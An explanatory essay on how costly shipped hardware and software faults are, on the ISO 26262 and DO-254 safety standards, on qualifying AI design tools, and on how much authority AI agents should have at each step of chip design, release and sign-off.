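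Mistakes in shipped software can be expensive, as they can in hardware. The strongest evidence is an update that CrowdStrike, a security company, released on 19 July 2024. It sent a small file to Windows computers running its Falcon program, to help the program recognise new attacks, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

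The underlying mistake was small. The new file's rules required 21 pieces of information, but the program that used them supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the twenty-first, it accessed memory it should not have. Falcon ran in the most privileged part of Windows, where such an error stops the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's checking software was also designed for 21 pieces of information, so it approved the rules in the file before release. Earlier tests had passed because their rules accepted any value in the last position, so the program never had to read that value. CrowdStrike then sent the file to all its customers at once. Many of them delayed new versions of the program itself as a precaution, but that setting did not apply to these smaller files.

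CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That would have fixed most of the problem for a web service, but many of the affected computers crashed each time they started, before they could download the correction. Someone had to start each of these in recovery mode and delete the file, often after finding a long key to unlock the encrypted disk. If half of the 8.5 million machines needed 15 minutes each, the work took about a million hours. The company said that about 99% of its Windows installations were running again ten days later.

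Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and told investors that the CrowdStrike failure had cost it roughly $500 million. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Samsung expected to lose a similar amount on the Note 7, but that figure covers the manufacturer's own losses, while the Parametrix figure is a modelled estimate of losses to CrowdStrike's customers.

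### Reversible and irreversible release

Whether a company can still reach a product and restore it predicts the cost of a mistake better than whether the mistake is in hardware or software. CrowdStrike's software update was easy to write and quick to correct, but for millions of computers its release was harder to reverse than many hardware faults. Intel, by contrast, expected to deal with a flaw in the Pentium II's silicon through software alone.

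A correction can repair a shipped product only if the product can still receive it and the fault has changed nothing permanently. The crashing computers could not receive one. Intel's voltage requests came from microcode, which can be updated, but they permanently changed the chips. Even when a product meets both conditions, its failure can cause lasting harm, such as a missed operation at a hospital whose computers are down.

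The number of units exposed before anyone reacts matters too, and here software can be worse.

| Product | From release to withdrawal or full recall | Units exposed |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's update | 78 minutes | 8.5 million computers |
| Galaxy Note 7, first version | 2 weeks | 2.5 million phones |
| Pentium | about 21 months | millions of processors |
| Chevrolet Bolt | more than 4 years | about 142,000 cars |

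CrowdStrike's faulty update reached about 109,000 computers a minute, assuming an even rate, which is faster than any factory could spread a fault. The company could easily have prevented most of the damage by sending the file to 1% of those machines first and waiting half an hour. Because the fault appeared immediately, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing updates in stages.

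Hardware makers can also release in stages, but it helps them less. Staged release works when a fault appears before the next stage begins. A small first batch of the Note 7 would probably have revealed the fires only after weeks, because they were so rare. Intel would have had to wait months between batches of its desktop processors to see the ageing, and few companies could hold back a product for that long.

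On average, hardware failures are therefore still harder to reverse than software failures. Every hardware failure described here that needed more than a workaround required replacing a part or the whole product, whereas CrowdStrike's customers could use the same computers again once they were repaired. Designers can make both hardware and software somewhat easier or harder to correct. A chip is easier to correct if it has spare settings and patchable microcode, and a security program is easier to correct if the computer can skip it after repeated crashes. If an AI pipeline is allowed to release software without approval, whether that software can disable its own means of repair matters as much as its test results.

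### What such cases can't show

Famous failures are a poor sample of the faults that reach customers. People remember the Pentium's division fault because it cost Intel $475 million, but it was only one of 21 entries on Intel's 1995 list of known faults for that processor. Anyone who judged hardware from famous cases would overestimate the typical cost of a fault that ships and learn nothing about how often one does. The software cases have the same bias, since few people write about the thousands of faulty updates that companies withdraw within the hour.

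The costs of different product failures aren't comparable, because some are accounting charges, which include unsold stock, and others are early estimates or lost sales. Customers' losses seldom appear in a manufacturer's filings. A company's choices also affect the total. Intel, for example, replaced processors for people who would never have noticed the fault.

People designed the chips, phones and cars in these failures, so the cases can't establish whether AI-made designs fail more or less often than those of human engineers. No widely reported field failure traces back to an AI-made hardware design, but that is weak evidence of safety because so few of these designs are in use. The Chip-Chat and QiMeng processors were research projects, and OpenAI planned to begin deploying Jalapeño only at the end of 2026.

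Chip companies have used AI for longer, but in a narrower role. Google says it has used a method called AlphaChip since 2020 to place circuit blocks in several generations of its AI accelerators, which now run in large numbers in its data centres. It has not reported a field failure caused by those placements, but companies rarely publish the causes of failures in their own data centres or say which blocks of a chip an AI system wrote or placed. No company has published the data needed for a fair comparison, which would be failure rates for AI-made and human-made blocks of similar difficulty over several years of use.

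## What safety standards require and how much an AI pipeline may decide alone

Makers of cars and aircraft can't wait for years of field data to learn whether a design is safe, so they follow standards that specify what evidence to collect beforehand. ISO 26262 covers electronics in road vehicles, and DO-254 covers electronics in aircraft. Both are older than AI agents, and most of their requirements concern how a team checks a design, whoever wrote it.

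### How the standards treat a design

Under ISO 26262, engineers first identify what could go wrong in the whole vehicle, then rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it matters, and how hard it would be for the driver to avoid harm. Together the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D. A sudden loss of braking on the open road gets the worst rating on all three and is ASIL D. If at least 90% of drivers could normally avoid a crash, the same failure would be ASIL C.

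DO-254 has levels from A to E, based on how severe the consequences of a failure would be (Jama Software, *What Is DO-254?*). A failure of level A hardware could bring down the aircraft, while a failure of level E hardware would not affect safety.

Engineers then write requirements that would prevent each hazard and make them traceable, which means anyone should be able to start from a block of RTL and find the requirement it serves, the hazard behind that requirement and the tests that check it. A missing link means that engineers have not implemented or tested a requirement, or that the chip contains circuitry that no requirement calls for.

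The FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022) explains how to apply DO-254 to chips at levels A to C. At levels A and B, someone independent must confirm that the requirements are correct and complete. The team must also define what the chip does with abnormal inputs, review each test against its requirement, and verify timing across the expected temperatures, voltages and manufacturing variation. The FAA warns that code coverage doesn't show whether the tests are complete.

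These rules apply to FPGAs as well as ASICs. An FPGA is cheaper to correct, but the FAA still requires companies to check it. A company that modifies an FAA-approved device has to assess whether the approval still holds. An AI pipeline that produces a new version every night would therefore produce far more versions than anyone could get approved.

A lighter process applies to devices that the FAA classes as simple, meaning that deterministic tests and analyses can show they work correctly under all foreseeable conditions. A small AI-written block with a complete formal proof might qualify, but a processor almost certainly would not.

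Both standards separate design faults from random hardware failures, such as a broken wire or a memory bit flipped by radiation. Engineers can estimate the rate of random failures from data on similar parts, so the standards set numerical targets for them. For ASIL D, the rate of random failures that violate a safety goal should be below 10 per billion hours. At least 99% of the relevant failure rate must come from faults that are harmless on their own or covered by a safety mechanism, and at least 90% of the faults that could later combine with another must be detectable. These figures come from the 2018 edition, which updated some hardware targets, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3*.

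A million cars driven for an hour a day could have almost four such failures a year and still meet the ASIL D rate. The aviation target is stricter. Under the safety rules for large aeroplanes, a system failure that would cause a crash should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, and it must not result from a single fault. DO-254 covers the development process for hardware in such systems and sets no failure rate of its own.

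Neither standard gives a numerical target for design faults. A fault like the Pentium's is in every copy of the chip, and how often it causes harm depends on what the chip calculates. At higher safety levels, the standards instead require more checking and greater independence for the people who do it. For an ASIL D function, the person who makes the final safety assessment must be independent of the development department in management, resources and authority to release the product.

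### Tool qualification step by step

Engineers rely on software to write, translate and check designs, so both standards require companies to determine how much trust each tool needs. Under ISO 26262, a company first describes how it will use the tool, then considers whether a malfunctioning tool could put a fault into the product or fail to detect one. If neither could happen, as with a program that only formats reports, the company needs no further evidence.

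If the tool could do harm, the company estimates how likely its other checks are to prevent or catch the tool's errors. High confidence in those checks gives tool confidence level 1, medium confidence gives level 2, and anything less gives level 3. According to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials*, tools at levels 2 and 3 must be qualified, but level 1 tools need no qualification.

Qualification means collecting evidence that the tool is suitable for this use. The company can cite past use, evaluate how the supplier developed the tool, test the tool, or choose one developed under a safety standard. For ASIL D, ISO 26262 recommends the last two most strongly. Jama Software's *The Importance of ISO 26262 in Automotive Development* stresses that the company using the tool is responsible for its confidence level, even if the vendor has suggested one. So an AI company can't sell a model that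 is "level 1" for every customer.

In the DO-254 process, the company addresses the same question sooner. After recording the tool's version and purpose, it determines whether something independent of the tool checks all of the tool's output. If so, the company doesn't have to qualify the tool. Otherwise, design tools at levels A to C and verification tools at levels A and B need further evidence. The FAA accepts a relevant history of use as part of that evidence, but for a design tool this history isn't enough on its own.

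Suppose one AI writes the RTL for a brake controller and another checks it. The first could introduce a fault, and the second could miss one. The table shows one reasonable reading of the two AIs' ISO 26262 levels under three arrangements.

| How the team checks the RTL | AI writer | AI checker |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' tests, a separate reference model and a formal tool, with the AI checker as an extra | Level 1 | Level 1 |
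| Mainly the AI checker, with some engineers' tests | Level 2 | Level 2 or 3 |
| Only the AI checker, which uses the same model as the writer | Level 3 | Level 3 |

Depending on the project, the same two programs could need no qualification or the most demanding kind. The last arrangement is so weak because the designer and checker share errors. An AI that writes tests is also harder to classify than it looks. The FAA treats a program that generates tests and uses coverage to decide when they are complete as a verification tool. This would include a system like AgentDV if a company relied on it that way.

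Qualifying an AI model would be difficult in practice. The evidence applies to one version in one environment, and AI companies release new models every few months. A company might spend half a year testing a checker and then find that the vendor had withdrawn it. This favours keeping AI at level 1, where the evidence comes from the other checks and remains useful when the model changes.

### What regulators and standards bodies said in 2025 and 2026

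ELISA, an open-source project on using Linux in safety-critical products, discussed the problem at a workshop in London in June 2026. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026) notes that AI gives probabilistic results, while qualification assumes that a tool behaves predictably. It also raises the question of whether anyone can estimate how often an AI tool raises false alarms or misses errors. It proposes keeping a human in the loop until the qualification standard changes. These working slides represent practitioners' views and have no regulatory force.

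The objection that AI is unpredictable is stronger for an AI that checks designs than for one that writes them. An AI may write different RTL each time, but each file stays fixed once written, and others can examine it. Human engineers don't write identical code twice either. But when an AI checker misses a fault, it may leave nothing to examine except a report that lists no problems.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took a position closer to the existing rules. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, it wrote that AI tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output (EASA, 2026). Otherwise, a company that relies on the output in safety-related work should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA also warned that placing a human in the loop is not enough, because people can trust a system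 too much or too little.

"Fully" is a demanding condition. It would not be met even if an engineer read a sample of the RTL and a test program covered most of its branches. *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) has a similar weakness. It proposes AI tools for designing, coding, testing and reviewing car software under ISO 26262, and would classify every tool and check its output with static analysis and code coverage. These measures catch many coding mistakes but not shared misunderstandings.

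Most of the other work concerns AI inside a vehicle or aircraft, such as a program that recognises runways. EASA's proposed rules of November 2025 mainly cover this kind of AI. The closest thing to a rule for AI-made designs is ISO/IEC TS 22440, a draft specification. Its scope, as published by the British standards body BSI, includes AI used to design, develop and verify safety functions. According to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The draft's third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026. According to the same ELISA slides, an aviation standard on AI, ED-324/ARP6983, is planned for the end of 2026.

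Until these documents are final, a company that wants to use AI-written RTL in a brake or a flight computer has to follow rules written for ordinary tools. Those rules allow it if the other checks are strong enough.

### Why failure-free hours can't show that a design is safe

A company might prefer to skip the argument about process and simply run the product until its safety is obvious. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is

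P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, the tester needs a run so long that a system failing at that rate would have had only a 5% chance of surviving it:

T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

Showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or 342,000 years on one unit. The ASIL D rate, which allows ten times as many failures, would still take about 34,000 years. If one failure occurs during the test, showing the one-in-a-billion rate takes about 4.7 billion hours.

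The classic version of this argument, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considers a software system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for one failure. Software is easy to correct, but that doesn't make it any easier to show that it is this reliable. The same difficulty applies to design faults in hardware.

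Fast iteration doesn't avoid the problem, because each correction produces a new design. Hours that the old version ran without failing count for the new one only if engineers can show that the change affected nothing else. Engineers could instead plot how the failure rate falls as they remove faults and extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first correction to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would need to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

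### Parallel units, accelerated tests, proof and redundancy

Running many units at once is most practical for cars. A million cars driven for an hour a day accumulate 3 billion hours in a little over eight years. A thousand airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take a thousand years. In both cases, the public takes the risk before the evidence arrives, and someone has to notice and report every relevant failure. Testers could instead run a million cheap chips in a laboratory for 125 days, but identical chips given identical inputs would reveal a design fault no better than one chip would. The inputs would have to be as varied as those in real use.

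Accelerated tests help when a system rarely has to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that, if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing to reach its first expected failure at the target rate. A system that receives ten inputs a second would need more than a million years, and flight controls work at about that speed or faster. Simulation doesn't accelerate chip testing, because it runs far more slowly than the chip itself. Heat and high voltage can speed up ageing, but they don't make an unusual sequence of inputs arrive any sooner.

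A formal proof doesn't rely on statistics, so it can give much stronger evidence about logic faults than any practical amount of testing. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that this works only if engineers design the system with proof in mind, including by limiting how many parts interact. An AI pipeline could do that, since it can rewrite a block with little effort when a proof is too hard. But a proof may still rest on a wrong rule or assumption, and nobody can express the chance of that as failures per billion hours.

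Redundancy looks even more promising in theory. Suppose three different versions of a program vote on an answer every second, and each version is wrong once in a million times. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two are wrong at once is about 3 in a trillion per answer, or one failure in about 93 million hours. Testers couldn't run a program long enough to confirm that rate directly, but they could check the one-in-a-million figure for a single version in about five weeks.

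The calculation holds only if the versions fail independently. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, the system could fail as often as about once in a hundred hours. Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independent versions would have produced. For very reliable systems, testing can't show whether failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe versions that fail together once in 10 million hours, which is hundreds of times more often than if they were independent, but a century of testing would most likely show no shared failure.

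Three copies of one chip protect against a broken wire in one of them, but they all contain the same design faults. Three different designs from the same AI model would need particularly good evidence that they are independent.

IEC 61508, the general standard on which ISO 26262 builds, recognises that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Both standards therefore rely on evidence about how a product was developed, though this doesn't prove a failure rate either. People trust such evidence partly because products developed this way have a good record, and human engineers built nearly all of those products. An AI pipeline can produce the same traceability tables and review reports in an afternoon, but their value as evidence depends on how well the work was checked.

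### Four proposals for dividing authority

Verkor's proposal gives agents the most freedom. Krishna and colleagues expect companies to split design teams of 100 or more people into small groups, each of which takes a product from concept to layout. Experienced architects would set the goals and judge the results, and agents would do almost everything else. Krishna and colleagues predict that these groups could tape out the most complex designs in 3 to 6 months. They also suggest that engineers write an overall test before the pipeline starts, so that it has a check the AI didn't write. The proposal doesn't cover safety certification, and human review was already the bottleneck in Verkor's own projects.

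Siemens' *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust* (2026) describes a system in which conventional, deterministic programs check an agent's decisions at every step against the physics of the design. In its example, an engineer has the agent characterise a library, which means measuring how fast each type of logic gate works at different voltages and temperatures. The engineer tells the agent to fix any problems by itself and leaves it running overnight. Siemens says work that used to take weeks now takes days.

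This is a good task to delegate, because a simulator can measure a gate's speed more reliably than a person can guess it, and nobody has manufactured anything yet. But the post is marketing for Siemens' tools, and it generalises from a task with unusually clear answers. A physics simulator can't determine, for example, whether a brake controller should ignore a second request or act on it.

According to Architecture 2.0, an online book from Harvard, how much AI may do alone should depend on the quality of the checks and how hard a mistake would be to undo. The basic rule in its *Why Classical Architecture Loops Strain* (2026) is that engineers should delegate a task only if they have a trusted way to reject a bad result. Software that can be tested and rolled back quickly allows a lot of automation. For RTL, layout and sign-off, the book recommends that AI narrow the options, organise evidence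 and make limited repairs, while an architect remains responsible for committing to the design.

The book also gives a formula for how much a cheap check can speed up decisions. In Architecture 2.0's *Loop Patterns Across the Stack* (2026), f is the share of decisions that the cheap check can settle correctly, r is its cost relative to a full review, and e is the extra cost of passing difficult cases upwards:

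S ≤ 1 / ((1 − f) + f·r + e)

Suppose a quick check takes 1% as long as a full review and e is 0.02. If the quick check can settle 90% of decisions, the team can make decisions up to 7.8 times faster. If it can settle only half, the limit is 1.9 times. The formula is Amdahl's law with review as the slow part, and the limit doesn't depend on how many designs the AI proposes. The result holds only if the quick check rarely passes a bad design or rejects a good one.

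When Google moved its internal software from Intel-type processors to Arm, an AI proposed repairs, and the system accepted them only if the software compiled and passed its tests. Another program monitored the software in use and moved failing jobs back to the old machines. The AI fixed about a third of the broken tests, and the engineers responsible for each program dealt with the rest. A chip team can also test changes before accepting them, but it has no comparable way to reverse a bad change once it has sold the chips.

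Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Electronic Design Automation*, surveyed 115 systems and looked at what happens when an agent hands its work to the next design stage. They argue that the receiving side should decide whether the work is acceptable. A correct file can still be unusable if, for example, it comes with timing constraints from an older version. Of the 63 systems that start from a human's written description, 52 reported the results of some check, but only two received a separate reference to check against.

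That is a serious gap, since most of these systems work at the stage where a misunderstanding enters the design. Liu and colleagues list the decisions someone must be responsible for, including overruling a tool, accepting the remaining risk and authorising an irreversible action, but they don't propose a fixed division of authority. They also call for studies to measure how much human effort these systems need, which would help test Verkor's prediction.

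### One fault and four actions

Suppose the first samples of an ASIL D brake controller come back from the factory with a fault. If two braking requests arrive in consecutive clock cycles, the chip drops the second. An AI agent finds the cause and proposes changing the design to store the second request until the chip has processed the first.

An RTL edit is easy to undo. The agent should show that a test for the fault failed before the edit and passes afterwards, that the older tests still pass, and that a formal tool finds no sequence in which the chip loses a request. Verkor and Siemens would let the agent do this alone. Architecture 2.0 groups RTL with layout and sign-off, which seems too cautious for an edit in a private copy. Requiring an engineer to approve every attempt would mostly add delay.

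ISO 26262 requires independent review before the edit becomes part of the official design, and a human reviewer can find mistakes in the requirement that the tools can't. If the second request asks for harder braking than the first, the requirement to store it may be wrong, because the car should brake harder immediately. Someone who understands brakes has to decide that and correct the requirement. The agent can then resume working alone.

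Building an FPGA prototype is also easy to reverse. The agent needs a design that has passed simulation, a record showing that all the design's files belong to the same version, and a budget for board time. All the proposals are compatible with letting the agent load new versions overnight within that budget. If the board controls a real brake, a mistake could injure someone, so a person should approve the set-up once. Engineers can also help find faults by choosing the tests, for instance by replaying pedal movements recorded in cars, but approving each load separately would find very few.

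Ordering a metal-layer change spends money that the company can't recover. The team needs fresh timing and layout checks, the FPGA results, and proof that the rewired gates match the corrected RTL. It also needs a list of every other fault found in the samples, so that it doesn't pay for another change a month later. Architecture 2.0 would require an architect's approval, and the questions in Liu and colleagues' survey imply that a named person should accept the remaining risk. Verkor's account leaves such decisions with its expert teams, while Siemens' post doesn't discuss who approves the spending. Human review is especially useful here because the change may involve only a few dozen gates, which two reviewers can examine in full in a day.

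If the fix needs more gates than the spare cells provide, the company has to release a full mask set. The tools may then move much of the layout, so earlier timing and power results no longer apply. The team needs complete sign-off using the manufacturer's own rules, a test result for every requirement, and an explanation of every warning that engineers accepted. An independent safety assessor should examine the evidence, and an executive who controls the budget should authorise the order. The four proposals contain no argument for leaving this decision to an agent.

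Nobody can review an entire chip design before signing off on it, so the final reviewers should concentrate on what the tools don't check, such as the requirements, the accepted warnings and the assumptions behind each proof. A manager who only confirms that every check passed adds accountability but probably won't find any errors.

The release rule can give a rough estimate of this. For illustration, assume a 5% chance that a serious fault remains at each action, a careful review that catches a fifth of such faults, and a quick one that catches a hundredth.

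| Action | Loss if the fault remains | Value of a careful review | Value of a quick review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing RTL | $200 | $2 | $0.10 |
| Building an FPGA prototype | $5,000 | $50 | $2.50 |
| Ordering a metal-layer change | $1 million | $10,000 | $500 |
| Releasing a full mask set | $20 million | $200,000 | $10,000 |

If a week's delay costs $100,000, a careful week-long review of the full mask set is worth the expense, but a quick review that takes a week to start loses money. A review of the metal-layer change saves money only if it takes hours rather than days. These calculations leave out injuries, so a company couldn't use them to justify skipping the independent review that ISO 26262 requires for a brake.

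The detection rates matter most in this calculation, and few companies know their own. A company could measure its rates by planting known faults in some designs before review and counting how many the reviewers find. If reviewers of AI-written designs miss nearly all of the planted faults, the company should change what it gives them to examine, because requiring another approval would only slow the process.
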